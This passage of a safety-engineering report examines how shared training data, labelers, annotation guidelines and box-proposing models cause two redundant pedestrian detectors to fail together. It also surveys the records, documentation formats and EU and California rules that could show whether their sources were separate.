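Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021) made the broadest comparison, in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*. They collected 82 models that classify ImageNet photographs and compared each with a standard network, ResNet-50. For the main comparison, they kept only models with 74% to 78% accuracy so that differences in accuracy would not distort the result. The models differed from ResNet-50 in their starting weights, training settings, network architecture, training method or training data.

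Error inconsistency is the share of images that exactly one of the two models gets right. Independent models at this accuracy would have an inconsistency of about 36%. If the two error rates are e₁ and e₂ and the inconsistency is d, both models are wrong on (e₁ + e₂ − d)/2 of the images. The last two columns of the table follow from that formula and the reported accuracies.

| What differs from ResNet-50 | Error inconsistency | ResNet-50's errors that the other model repeats | φ |
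|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights only | 8.5% | 83% | 0.76 |
| Training settings | 8.5–11.3% | 80–84% | 0.70–0.77 |
| Architecture | 10.3–14.7% | 70–79% | 0.60–0.71 |
| Training method | 12.5–12.8% | 75–78% | 0.65–0.66 |
| Training data | 12.5–23.0% | 53–71% | 0.37–0.65 |
| Independent models | about 36% | about 24% | 0 |

Different data gave the largest reduction, but the four models in that row differ in more than their data. Three are versions of CLIP and ALIGN, which learned to match web images with their accompanying text, so their training method and type of label also differed. The fourth is a vision transformer, a newer architecture, trained in the ordinary way on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection from the same project. It repeated 71% of ResNet-50's errors, while another vision transformer, trained only on the standard ImageNet images, repeated 73%. The extra data, which came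 from a related source, seems to have reduced shared errors only slightly more than the change of architecture alone.

The CLIP and ALIGN results also show an effect of labels. One large CLIP model had never learned from ImageNet's labels, and its errors had a φ of 0.40 with those of ResNet-50. After Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues fitted a final layer to ImageNet's training labels, φ rose to 0.50. The CLIP model's accuracy also rose, from 77% to 85%, and the share of images that both models got wrong fell from 12.8% to 11.0%. Sharing labels therefore made the pair more reliable, at least as judged by ImageNet's own labels, even though the two models' errors became more alike.

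Training on different data also changed which images were hard for the models. A smaller CLIP model did better on man-made objects, while ResNet-50 did better on nature photographs. Models that differed only in architecture did not show this pattern. Similarly, if one pedestrian detector were trained mostly on city traffic and the other on country roads, each might detect some pedestrians the other misses.

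Li and colleagues compared architectures on a smaller scale, with 2,000 training images of everyday objects. The errors of two convolutional networks correlated strongly with each other but only weakly with those of the other types. Correlations were more widespread among language models fine-tuned on the same financial news. Li and colleagues attribute this to the models' similar architecture. Every model in each comparison learned from the same examples, so these results cannot show how separate data would have affected the correlations.

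### Shared pre-trained models

Krishna, Garg and colleagues (2022), in *Downstream Datasets Make Surprisingly Good Pretraining Corpora*, came close to varying only the data source. They pre-trained one small language-model architecture either on Wikipedia and books or on the task's own text, then fine-tuned both versions on the same labeled examples.

When judging whether two questions mean the same thing, two models with the same pre-training text had an error inconsistency of about 5%, compared with 8.9% for models with different pre-training text. Given the reported accuracies, this means the share of errors the two models had in common fell from about 74% to 53%. When judging whether one sentence follows from another, inconsistency rose from about 7% to 15%, and the share of common errors fell from about 83% to 62%. On the easy task of sorting Wikipedia articles by topic, the models were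 wrong less than 1% of the time, and different pre-training hardly changed which articles they got wrong.

Averaging the predictions of models with different pre-training did not consistently beat averaging two with the same pre-training. When one model is right and the other is wrong but more confident, the average can still be wrong. If either of two detectors can trigger the brakes, one correct detection is enough, so missed detections would fall by as much as joint failures do, though the system would also brake on either detector's false alarms.

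*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), a study of language models that judge other models' answers, also reports more correlated errors between two models that shared their training. These two judges had the same base model and the same further training, but with different random choices. Their error correlation was 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models in the study.

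Bommasani and colleagues trained models to recognize earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities, either from scratch or starting from CLIP. The models trained from scratch had the highest ratio of joint failures, although Bommasani and colleagues had expected the models built on CLIP to fail together more. They suggest that the models trained from scratch picked up peculiarities of the celebrity photographs, while CLIP's much broader training kept the models built on it from doing so. A shared pre-trained model can therefore remove one source of joint failures while adding another. Among the models built on CLIP, those that kept it unchanged and trained only a new final layer failed together more than those that retrained it throughout.

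Li and colleagues also fine-tuned various pre-trained models on several datasets, but they correlated average error rates. For example, the networks VGG16 and VGG19 led to fewer errors than two ResNets on every image dataset. This shows that a good starting model tends to be good for many tasks. An assessor cannot turn those correlations into a β, because average error rates don't show whether two models fine-tuned from the same starting model fail on the same images.

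*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of language models, has a similar limit. It used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, one with 71 models and the other with 349. On the first, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guessing among the three wrong options. On the second, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guessing.

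These percentages are not values of β, because they don't measure how often both models are wrong. Two models that fail independently have a β of 0, but if one wrong option is especially plausible, they may both pick it in 60% of the cases where both are wrong. Two other models might always fail on the same questions but never choose the same wrong option, which would give them 0% agreement and a β of 100%. A pedestrian detector has only one way to miss somebody, so any two detectors agree on all their joint misses.

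On the larger leaderboard, models agreed about 7 percentage points more often if they shared a developer and about 8 points more often if they shared an architecture. On the smaller leaderboard, a model one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed with an average model about 5.5 points more often. Kim and colleagues had no variable for training data, so they could not determine whether models from one developer agree because they share data or because of something else about how the company builds them.

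Models from different companies can give the same wrong answers. A model from Google and one from Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Those questions made up about 22% of the total. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two models were related, and an assessor who had only the suppliers' names would have taken them for separate models.

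### What separate data adds, and what it leaves

On ImageNet, two copies of ResNet-50 with different starting weights are both wrong on about 19.4% of images. Pairs with different architectures are both wrong on 16.5% to 18.6%, a reduction of 4% to 15%. Pairs trained on different data are both wrong on 12.5% to 16.6%, a reduction of 15% to 35%, but they also differ in architecture and usually in training method, which contributes to the reduction. In the study by Krishna and colleagues, which changed only the pre-training text, joint failures fell by about 28% and 25% on the two harder tasks and about 6% on the easy one.

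A checklist could therefore reasonably give a different data source at least as much weight as a different architecture. The same evidence supports little or no credit for splitting one large collection in two or adding more data from a related source. Pre-training data must count as part of the source, because it affected joint failures even when the fine-tuning data was identical. Annex D favors different technology over different people, so by the same logic images from another kind of camera in another country should get more credit than a second batch from the same fleet of cars.

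No pair in these experiments came close to independence. If ResNet-50 and ALIGN failed independently, both would be wrong on 5.8% of images, but both were wrong on 12.5%. They achieved only about half of the possible reduction in shared errors. Their φ of 0.37 corresponds to a β of about 45% at that error rate, nine times the highest value in Annex D for logic. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) tested five language models on 500 everyday calculations and found correlations between models of about 0.38 to 0.65.

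Inputs that are hard for every model, as in Eckhardt and Lee's theory, probably explain some, but not all, of the remaining overlap in errors. CLIP and ALIGN learned from web images that may overlap with ImageNet, which also comes from the web. A wrong label in the test set also makes two correct models look as if they failed together. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel and colleagues found that more capable language models make more similar mistakes. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty does not explain this trend.

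Ordinary programs written separately can fail on the same specific inputs. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a 1986 study by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in which 27 students independently wrote the same missile-defense program. The new study replaced the students with AI coding agents from several companies, which wrote the program in three programming languages, and 48 versions passed the entry test. Two or more versions failed together on 429 of a million random inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently.

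Most of the faulty programs mishandled the same two conditions in the specification. These conditions required the smallest circle that encloses three points, but many programs computed the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger. In 158 pairs of programs from different agents, both programs failed at least once, and in 87 of those pairs they failed on exactly the same inputs. Ron and colleagues list overlapping training data and the shared specification as possible reasons. Voting among three programs still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

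These values of φ and β are not suitable for direct use in an assessment of the two pedestrian detectors, because the models in Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues' main comparison got about a quarter of the images wrong, far more than a braking system could tolerate, and the mix of easy and hard inputs on a road is different. However, a low error rate does not guarantee low dependence. In Doran and Reif's tests, where the best networks misclassified less than 0.5% of the digits, the second network still repeated more than half of the better one's errors.

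## How do shared labelers and guidelines put the same error into two models?

Two pedestrian detectors trained on different images can still make the same mistake if the same people labeled both sets, or if different people followed the same guidelines. Individual labelers' random slips mostly disappear in training. A labeling team's habits affect both detectors only if that team labeled both sets. A bad rule in a guideline affects both whenever their labelers use that guideline, even if the labelers work for different companies. No published study seems to have measured coincident failure while changing only the labelers or only the guidelines, so the evidence on each is indirect.

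### Slips, habits and rules

Suppose a detector learns to give each kind of pedestrian a score equal to the share that were labeled in its training images, and the car brakes when the score is above 50%. The table uses invented numbers for pedestrians more than half hidden by a parked car.

| Why labels are missing | Half-hidden pedestrians with a label | Does the car brake? | Detectors affected |
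|---|---|---|---|
| Each labeler overlooks 10% at random | 90% | Yes | None |
| One company's staff usually skip them to save time | 30% | No | Any that learned from this company's labels |
| The guideline tells labelers to skip them, and nearly all comply | 5% | No | Any whose labelers used this guideline |

Real detectors recognize some half-hidden pedestrians because those pedestrians resemble fully visible ones. This is why detectors in the earlier example missed 35% of half-hidden pedestrians under such a guideline rather than all of them.

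Random labeling mistakes average out only when there are enough examples. If a training set contains three wheelchair users and labelers miss 10% of people at random, the chance that at least two of the three have no label is 2.8%. Two detectors trained on those labels would both learn from the same omissions. With 30 wheelchair users, the chance that at least half have no label is below one in a million.

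*How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) estimates that Laya, a small text classifier, would lose about 0.1 percentage points of accuracy if 3.5% of its training labels were wrong at random. It would lose 1.3 points if the same number of errors were systematic, with every wrong label going to an easily confused option. Both figures are interpolated from runs with more errors, and the first is too small to distinguish from zero.

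*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) separates similar sources of error in real labels. Four people judged whether one sentence follows from another for 500 sentence pairs, then reviewed the labels two months later. Of the estimated variation in errors due to the sentence pair, the labeler or the round of labeling, about 80% came from the pair, 13% from the labeler and 7% from the round. Most of this variation therefore reflects how hard each pair was, but some labelers were also consistently more accurate than others.

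Chew and colleagues counted a label as wrong if it differed from the consensus. If all four labelers had followed the same faulty rule, the consensus would have been wrong too, and the analysis would have found no error. Disagreement among labelers can therefore reveal slips and habits, but not a faulty rule they all follow.

### Habits of people and companies

The best-known evidence that models learn labelers' habits comes from language research. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) studied three datasets of questions or sentences that paid workers wrote to train models. A few workers wrote most of each dataset, and one wrote 24% of OpenBookQA, a set of science questions.

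When Geva and colleagues added each worker's identity to the input, a model's accuracy on OpenBookQA rose from 52.2% to 56.4%. They then held back all the examples from five workers at a time, trained the model on the rest, and tested it on the held-back examples. Accuracy was 12 to 23 percentage points lower than with a random split in all five trials. On the other two datasets, it was lower in only about half the trials.

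The held-back workers might have written harder questions. To check this for the most productive workers, Geva and colleagues moved as much as 30% of one worker's examples into the training set. Accuracy on the rest of that worker's examples rose by 10 to 20 points on two of the datasets, so the model had needed to learn that person's habits. Accuracy hardly changed on the third and largest dataset, which has about 400,000 sentence pairs written by 380 workers.

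These workers wrote the examples as well as the answers, which left far more room for personal style than drawing a box around a pedestrian does. We therefore can't use the 23-point drop to estimate how much a shared labeling team would matter for two detectors. The drop does suggest that a large dataset from many people is less affected by any one person's habits.

Image labelers can also make systematic errors. Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025), in *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development*, interviewed 20 experts from six companies and four research institutes working on automated driving. One described systematic labeling errors in subsets of the data, such as red cars, and suggested that supervisors might have interpreted the task differently. If a supervisor settles doubtful cases for a whole team, everyone on it can adopt that supervisor's interpretation.

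Label quality can vary greatly between suppliers. In *Quality Assured*, Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues (2024) had four labeling companies and workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, outline surgical instruments in the same video images. Marketplace workers deliberately labeled about 20% of their images carelessly to collect the pay, while the companies delivered no such work. Rädsch and colleagues did not report whether different companies made mistakes on the same images, which an assessor would need to know before giving credit for using two companies.

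### Rules that every labeler repeats

Instructions can affect the work of companies that share no staff. *Labeling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis* (Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues, 2022) reports an earlier experiment with the same kind of surgical images. The 864 labelers, from the four companies and the marketplace, each worked from one of three versions of the instructions. The shortest had 168 words, the second had 446, and the third added example pictures.

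The longer text made no clear difference. Adding pictures reduced severe errors, where an outline missed the instrument entirely, at all five suppliers, by 14% to 52% with a median of 34%. The same change in the instructions therefore affected five separate workforces in the same way. Here it improved the labels, but a misleading picture could presumably have spread a mistake just as widely.

Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, found that unwanted patterns spread from the example questions in instructions to the questions workers write. They examined 14 language datasets whose instructions included such examples. On average, 73% of a dataset's examples shared one pattern of words, and the same pattern appeared in about 60% of the questions workers then wrote. In one dataset on the duration of events, every example began with "how long", as did 88% of the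 test questions. For two datasets, they also looked at questions written without any examples, and the patterns were much less common.

A reviewer may not catch a bad rule. In the 2024 study, the labeling companies' own reviewers corrected the work before delivery. With the two more detailed versions of the instructions, their corrections made no difference to the typical quality of the outlines at two companies and improved it by less than 2% at the other two. Most of the severe errors remained. The reviewers had the same instructions as the labelers, and a reviewer who follows a guideline to skip half-hidden pedestrians will approve an image in which those pedestrians have no boxes.

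In driving data, even the definition of a pedestrian can be unclear. Saeeda and colleagues' interviewees reported that guidelines did not strictly define which pedestrians were "relevant", or settle whether someone on a scooter counted. *RE for AI in Practice* (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper from the same interviews, also reports uncertainty about whether a construction worker is a pedestrian, and an instruction to mark only visible parts that labelers interpreted in different ways. These practitioners' accounts concern people a braking system must not miss, but they don't measure how often detectors fail.

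The interviews also show why an assessor should look beyond a guideline's title. One expert described carmakers' requirements reaching labelers incomplete or altered after passing through several suppliers, so two companies that nominally use the same guideline may work from different versions. Two guidelines with different titles may also derive from the same carmaker's requirements and contain the same rule about hidden pedestrians.

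Zimmermann, Szeto and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking a Benchmark*, came closest to testing how new labelers and a new guideline affect a detector. They worked for Sama, a labeling company whose staff relabeled all 123,287 training and validation images in MS-COCO, a widely used public collection. The new guideline called for tighter outlines and separate labels on people in crowds. Zimmermann and colleagues trained the same kind of detector on each set of labels and scored both detectors against both sets. They used average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more objects with fewer false detections.

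| Labels used for training | Score on original labels | Score on Sama's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Original MS-COCO | 40.3 | 39.1 |
| Sama | 38.4 | 40.9 |

Each detector beat the other by almost 2 points on the labels it was trained on. But the labelers and the guideline changed together, so nobody can tell which caused the difference. Sama's staff also started from the old labels. Zimmermann and colleagues did not count how often both detectors missed the same object.

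Researchers could separate the effects of shared labelers and shared guidelines with labels like those from the surgical images. All five suppliers labeled the same images under each of the three versions of the instructions, with different people for each version. Researchers could train one model on each of the 15 sets of labels and count the errors that each pair of models shares. Pairs with the same instructions but different suppliers would show the effect of changing the labelers, and pairs with the same supplier but different instructions would show the effect of changing the guideline. But the three versions describe the same task in more or less detail, so they would probably differ less than guidelines by different authors.

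### Separate labelers who start from the same labels

Many labelers now correct boxes that a model has proposed on an image, instead of drawing them from scratch. If two labeling companies use the same model, its mistakes can enter both datasets even if the companies have different staff and guidelines.

Suppose two companies label the same images from scratch, and each overlooks 20% of half-hidden pedestrians at random. About 4% will have no label in either dataset. Now suppose both companies start from boxes proposed by the same model, which leaves out 40% of these pedestrians, and each company adds half of the missing boxes at random. Each dataset still lacks 20%, but about 10% now have no label in either. If the companies label different images, no pedestrian is missing from both datasets, but both have too few labels for the kinds of pedestrian the model tends to miss.

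The size of the effect depends on how readily labelers accept what they see on the screen. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* while relabeling four public image collections. Labelers usually saw a class for each object that other people, not a model, had proposed. A smaller group labeled some of the same objects without a proposal. Seeing a proposal raised the share of labelers who chose that class by 17 percentage points for kitchen objects and by 6 points for Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes. It did not raise the share for KITTI, another street collection.

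Experiments with proposals from AI models also give mixed results. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), crowdworkers' answers on a deliberately ambiguous task shifted toward a language model's suggestions. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people who checked an AI model's labels on tables of emissions data tended only slightly to leave errors unreported. The accuracy of the labels in the first three tables did not affect how they treated the next seven. Labelers are therefore most likely to accept a proposal when the right answer is unclear, as it often is with a half-hidden pedestrian.

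In driving, one of Saeeda and colleagues' interviewees described labelers who trusted their tools too much and "rubber-stamped" automatic labels. Tools can also direct attention away from some mistakes. *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (2026) describes an experiment in which reviewers who could see how uncertain a model was about each proposed box edited low-uncertainty boxes less often than reviewers who couldn't. This saves time if the uncertainty estimates are accurate, but if the model assigns low uncertainty to incorrect boxes, reviewers at both companies may miss the same errors.

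When Sama relabeled MS-COCO, the new guideline was to ignore very small objects. Some staff took this as an instruction to delete the existing labels on such objects, and others left them in place. The new dataset therefore contains some small-object labels only because earlier labelers had drawn them.

Using two different models to propose boxes around pedestrians may help, but you can't tell from a list of suppliers whether the models' errors differ. Kim and colleagues compared language models and found that recorded characteristics such as developer, architecture and accuracy explained only 34% to 62% of the variation in how much pairs of models agreed on errors. Models that propose boxes may behave differently from language models.

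Two companies can also share labelers through a subcontractor. If each sends 60% of its images to the same outside firm, and its staff never label people on scooters, more than half the scooter riders in each dataset will lack labels. It is unclear how often this happens. Saeeda and colleagues describe work and instructions passing between several vendors but give no figures on shared workforces. Geva and colleagues found that a few workers can produce much of a dataset, so a small overlap in staff could account for a large share of the data. This suggests counting shared labels as well as shared staff.

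### Errors that the test set hides

A shared guideline can also keep developers from discovering the mistake. Two detectors trained under the rule to skip half-hidden pedestrians might each miss 35% of them and nobody else. If 5,000 of 100,000 encounters involve a half-hidden pedestrian, each detector misses 1,750 of these, and both miss the same pedestrian in about 610 encounters.

If labelers prepare the test set under the same guideline, those 5,000 half-hidden pedestrians have no labels. The test covers only the other 95,000 and shows no misses by either detector, and therefore no coincident failures. It also counts each detector's 3,250 correct detections of half-hidden pedestrians as false alarms. A better detector that misses only 5% of them would get 4,750 false alarms, so a developer who chose between detectors on this test would pick the more dangerous one.

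Penquitt and colleagues relabeled KITTI. They asked labelers to mark every visible object, including uncertain and partly hidden ones, and had at least 11 people judge each object's class. The number of labeled objects rose by 60%. The team then scored detectors against the old and new labels.

| Detector | Trained on KITTI's original labels? | Score on original labels | Score on new labels |
|---|---|---|---|
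| RT-DETR | Yes | 78.5 | 27.3 |
| YOLOv8 | Yes | 74.7 | 26.7 |
| Faster R-CNN | Yes | 65.3 | 26.7 |
| Grounding DINO | No | 29.2 | 39.4 |

All three detectors trained on KITTI scored far above Grounding DINO, a general-purpose detector, on the original labels but below it on the new ones. Relabeling had less effect on the other three collections, where rankings stayed largely the same. On Cityscapes, the trained detectors' scores rose slightly.

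Part of the drop on KITTI comes from different labeling rules. The original labelers marked some areas as "don't care", which tests should ignore, while the new labels cover those areas too. Most of the added objects were also small or doubtful. Among objects at least 40 pixels tall that labelers clearly agreed on, missing labels came to only 2.4% of the original total. But small and doubtful objects don't explain the whole drop, because RT-DETR's score on large objects also fell, from 80.2 to 44.4.

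*From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025), an earlier audit by the same group, examined 1,497 KITTI images with 896 pedestrian labels and found 228 unlabeled pedestrians, about one for every four labeled. Two detectors tested on the original labels could both miss all 228 without changing their measured miss rates.

Geva and colleagues recommended using different people to label the training and test data. That would expose personal habits, but new labelers following the old guideline would still leave out half-hidden pedestrians. Parmar and colleagues found the instructions' word patterns in 59% of training questions and 62% of test questions. Smaller models trained only on questions with the pattern scored, on average, about a quarter lower on test questions without it. A test set made entirely of questions with the pattern would have hidden this weakness.

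An independent source of test labels can show how much error shared labels hide. Laya's test labels came from the same source as its training labels, so *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* checks them against a language model from another family. The second model disagreed with 37 of 1,065 test labels. Laya was wrong on 40% of those items and 12% of the rest, but the disputed items accounted for only 11% of its errors. The check would miss any mistake that both language models made, and the shared errors that Kim and colleagues found make such mistakes a real possibility.

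Doubtful test labels can also exaggerate joint failures. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) studied models that detect sexism in Arabic comments and found that every model's errors were concentrated on comments that had divided the three human labelers. When two labelers outvote the third, two models that agree with the third both count as wrong. Whether an image shows a pedestrian usually has a definite answer, but labelers may also disagree about a distant shape at night. Before counting such a case as a joint failure, an assessor should check the original image or data from another sensor.

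### Do different guidelines define different tasks?

An engineer could object that detectors trained under different guidelines are not two channels for the same function. If one learns to box only the visible part of a person and the other the whole body, their boxes will differ even when both detectors work perfectly. Zimmermann and colleagues' results support this objection. When they scored one complete set of human labels against another, as if it were a detector's output, it reached only 47 to 48 out of 100. They warn that merging datasets with conflicting styles may make a model's behavior unpredictable. *Label Convergence* (2024) treats such contradictions as limiting the score any model can reach, and gives the example of two people who boxed the same cupboard, one including its drawer and the other leaving it out.

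The objection is sound for a single model trained on a mixture of styles, and for any test that compares exact box positions. It is weaker for two detectors that can each trigger the brakes, because each has to detect a pedestrian in time but their boxes don't have to match.

Both channels can therefore have the same safety requirement, such as detecting every person the car might hit, including people who are only partly visible. Separate authors can then write the rules for applying it. One guideline might tell labelers to mark every visible head, torso or limb. Another might tell them to estimate each person's full outline and to check earlier and later video frames when in doubt. Labelers using the first might overlook a person whose coat blends into a wall, while those using the second might notice the person moving a few frames later.

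An assessor would have to check each guideline against the requirement before giving credit for differences between the guidelines. A rule to skip half-hidden pedestrians fails the requirement, and keeping it in one guideline for variety would only make one detector worse. An overly broad guideline is also a problem, because the car brakes on either detector's false alarms.

Separate authors can still make the same mistake. In the earlier example, half of all guidelines contained the skip rule, so two detectors would both have it 50% of the time if they shared a guideline and 25% of the time if their guidelines were written independently. Both authors also work from the same requirement. If it does not mention people on scooters, both may leave them out, much as the coding agents in Ron and colleagues' experiment mishandled the same two conditions in their common specification.

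Several people interviewed by Saeeda and colleagues wanted common labeling standards, and one complained that every company follows its own guideline. A common guideline would make suppliers easier to compare and might remove some bad rules, but any bad rule left in it would affect the detectors of every supplier that adopted it.

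## What records show that sources, labelers and guidelines were separate?

To show that two detectors had separate sources, labelers or guidelines, an assessor has to compare records for both, because even a complete record for one doesn't show what was used for the other. Existing formats for documenting datasets cover sources fairly well, labelers less well, and the origins of guidelines hardly at all. Developers also leave out much of the information these formats call for, and an assessor has to judge how far to trust what they do provide.

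### Comparing two histories

The table shows invented records for the two pedestrian detectors.

| Record | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 400,000 from Hamburg, 2023 | 300,000 from Turin, 2024 |
| Labeling company | Company P | Company Q |
| Guideline | Supplier A's own | Supplier B's own |
| Firm that drew the boxes | P for half the images, R for the rest | Q for 60% of the images, R for the rest |
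| Document behind the guideline | The carmaker's 2021 requirements | The carmaker's 2021 requirements |
| Pre-trained model | Network N | Network N |

The last three rows show that the suppliers used the same subcontractor, guidelines with a common origin and the same pre-trained model. An assessor who read only the first three rows would conclude that the suppliers had worked separately. Supplier A could not have discovered the overlap from its own files, because nothing in them looks unusual until someone compares them with supplier B's.

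Two datasets contracted from different suppliers can contain the same errors if both suppliers used the same subcontractor, or the same model to propose boxes for labelers to correct. The comparison therefore has to cover the raw images, the people who drew the boxes and the model each supplier started from.

Gaps in either history limit what the comparison can show. If 10% of detector A's images have no recorded origin, up to 40,000 of them could come from a collection that supplier B also used. Even that 10% could contain most of the examples of a rare case, such as wheelchair users, because suppliers have a reason to buy extra images of cases that their own recordings lack.

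Overlap is also easier to prove than separateness. One invoice from subcontractor R to each labeling company proves that the companies shared a workforce, but an assessor needs a complete list of each company's subcontractors to prove that they didn't.

### What to record for each claim

The three claims need different records, and each supplier has to keep all of them.

| Claim | Fields for each detector |
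|---|---|
| Separate sources | Collection campaign and who ran it; sites and dates; public and purchased datasets; hashes of the image files; pre-trained model and its training data |
| Separate labelers | Labeling company and subcontractors; an identifier for each worker and the number of labels they produced; model that proposed boxes, with its version; people who checked the labels |
| Separate guidelines | Full text; authors; version history, with the images labeled under each version; documents the authors copied or adapted; answers to labelers' questions |

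A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file's contents. Identical files have identical hashes, so an assessor can find shared images by comparing two lists of hashes without seeing the images. But saving an image again at lower quality changes its hash. Perceptual hashes, which stay similar when images look similar, can identify many of these copies.

If two fleets photographed the same streets in the same month, neither kind of hash would detect the overlap, because no files would match. The experiments with split datasets suggest that two samples from one source add little protection, so the record needs the campaign, sites and dates as well as the hashes.

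The number of labels per worker matters because a few workers shared by two companies can produce a large share of the labels. Worker identifiers rarely match between companies, so an assessor may need payroll or subcontracting records to identify the shared workers.

Answers to labelers' questions belong with the guideline because a supervisor's ruling can become an unwritten rule, such as that someone on a scooter is not a pedestrian. Labelers using two differently worded guidelines could then make the same omission.

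Suppliers need the same records for their test data, since a guideline shared between training and test labels can hide a detector's errors.

Much of this would already be normal practice for a safety engineer. The IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from a British engineering institution, recommends configuration management for data as well as hardware and software. Configuration management means tracking every version of a component and where it came from. A supplier that does this for its images could extend it to guidelines and labeling contracts at little extra cost if it starts before labeling begins.

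### What existing formats cover

The best-known format is the datasheet, which Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) adapted from the electronics industry in *Datasheets for Datasets*. In that industry, every component comes with a document on its characteristics and test results. A datasheet for a dataset covers its purpose, contents, collection and recommended uses. According to *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025), the creators also report who collected the data and whether and how they cleaned or labeled it.

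The answers are free text, so datasheets are hard to compare. "Contractors labeled the images in 2024" would answer the question about labeling without identifying the contractors. Later templates are more specific. In *Data Cards* (2022), creators give collection dates and choose from a list of collection methods that includes vendors, other existing datasets and "unknown". The last option lets an assessor distinguish a known gap from a question skipped by mistake. *On the Readiness of Scientific Data for a Fair and Transparent Use* (2024) lists the labeling software and the methods for checking labels as things to document.

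Programs can read some newer formats directly. Croissant, a 2024 format from the industry consortium MLCommons, stores file hashes, and an extension to it has fields for the annotation process, the labeling platform and any automatic labeling tools. It is the closest format to the labeling fields above, though a dataset's creator can fill in its fields with only a general description. SPDX 3.0, a Linux Foundation format for listing software components, gained a dataset profile the same year. It covers the collection process, preprocessing and sensors, and can link a model to the datasets it was trained on, but it has no separate field for labelers.

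ISO/IEC 5259-4 (2024), part of a series of standards on data quality for machine learning, describes processes for managing data quality, including during labeling. A company that follows it should have better records, but two companies could both follow it and still send their images to the same subcontractor.

Developers often combine old datasets into new ones and lose the documentation of the originals. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023) proposes a "Data Provenance Card" that links to each original dataset and its documentation. When a developer merges two datasets, a program can merge their cards. If both detectors' suppliers kept such cards, an assessor could search them for an original dataset that they share.

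Companies that buy and sell data have made a similar effort. The Data & Trust Alliance, a group of large companies, wrote a standard that, according to *Data Authenticity, Consent, & Provenance for AI are all broken* (2024), lets users trace where data came from. The alliance, IBM, Microsoft and others then proposed a committee at the standards body OASIS. Its aim, stated in OASIS's *Call for Participation*, is to track lineage and collection details down to individual tables and columns. The committee's first draft, dated May 7, 2026, was open for public comment until June 12, according to OASIS's *Invitation to comment on DPS TC's Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0 CSD01* (2026). The announcement covers the origin, movement, integrity and quality of data, but does not mention labelers or annotation guidelines.

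None of these formats proves that a detector was trained on the recorded dataset. Software developers solve a similar problem with signed build attestations. The computer that builds a program lists the hashes of its inputs and output, then adds a digital signature that reveals any later change. A training system could sign the same kind of list for a detector, with the image and label files as inputs and the trained model as output. An assessor could then check that the car contains that model and that the supplier's records describe those files. The signature would not show who drew the boxes, and it is only as trustworthy as the system that produced it.

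The largest gap in these records is the history of guidelines. A datasheet or Croissant record can include a guideline or link to it, but neither format has a standard field for the document that the guideline was copied from. An assessor will probably have to request that information separately.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires documentation close to what an assessor needs. Under the European Commission's *Annex 4*, the technical file for a high-risk AI system must include, where relevant, the provenance of the training data, how the developer obtained and selected it, and the labeling procedures. Developers keep this file for authorities and certifiers instead of publishing it. Its description of the datasets is only general and might not name a subcontractor.

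The duty does not apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment postponing it entered into force on July 27, 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027, for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028, for AI inside certain regulated products. The 2027 date covers systems in critical infrastructure, such as a pair of models that shuts down a gas supply.

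The direct duty does not cover the two pedestrian detectors, because EU vehicle approval law is listed in Section B of Annex I of the Act, and most of the high-risk rules do not apply to that section. Regulators only have to take those rules into account when they write new vehicle rules. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules* explains that the amendment put machinery in the same position. According to SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*, the Commission can instead add AI requirements under the EU's machinery law.

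Providers of general-purpose models, such as large language models, have a separate duty to publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what they must publish. A pedestrian detector is too specialized to need a summary, but if a supplier built its detector from a general-purpose model, the summary for that model could help.

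| Part of the training history | What the provider publishes |
|---|---|
| General-purpose model it modified | Name, with a link to that model's summary |
| Large public datasets | Name and link |
| Smaller public datasets | General description |
| Data licensed from rights holders | Whether there is any, and its type, such as text or images |
| Other private datasets | Names only if already publicly known, otherwise a general description |
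| Datasets that people labeled for the provider | Narrative description |
| AI models used to clean or enrich data | Nothing |

The last two rows matter most for labeling. A provider can describe its human-labeled data without naming the company or supplying the guideline. The exemption for enriching data also seems to cover a model that proposes labels.

A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type, so a provider that used 100 million public images would have to name only datasets of more than 3 million images. MS-COCO is much smaller and could be in two models' training data without being named in either summary. Summaries that name the same dataset prove an overlap, but the training data may still overlap when they name different ones.

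Providers of models that were on the EU market before August 2, 2025, have until August 2, 2027, to publish. If they no longer have some of the information, or if finding it would be a disproportionate burden, they can state and justify the gap, but an assessor still lacks the record.

California has required developers of generative AI to publish a similar summary since January 1, 2026. Mondaq's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* lists 12 categories of information, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the types of labels and the period of collection. None of the categories covers who applied the labels or what instructions they followed.

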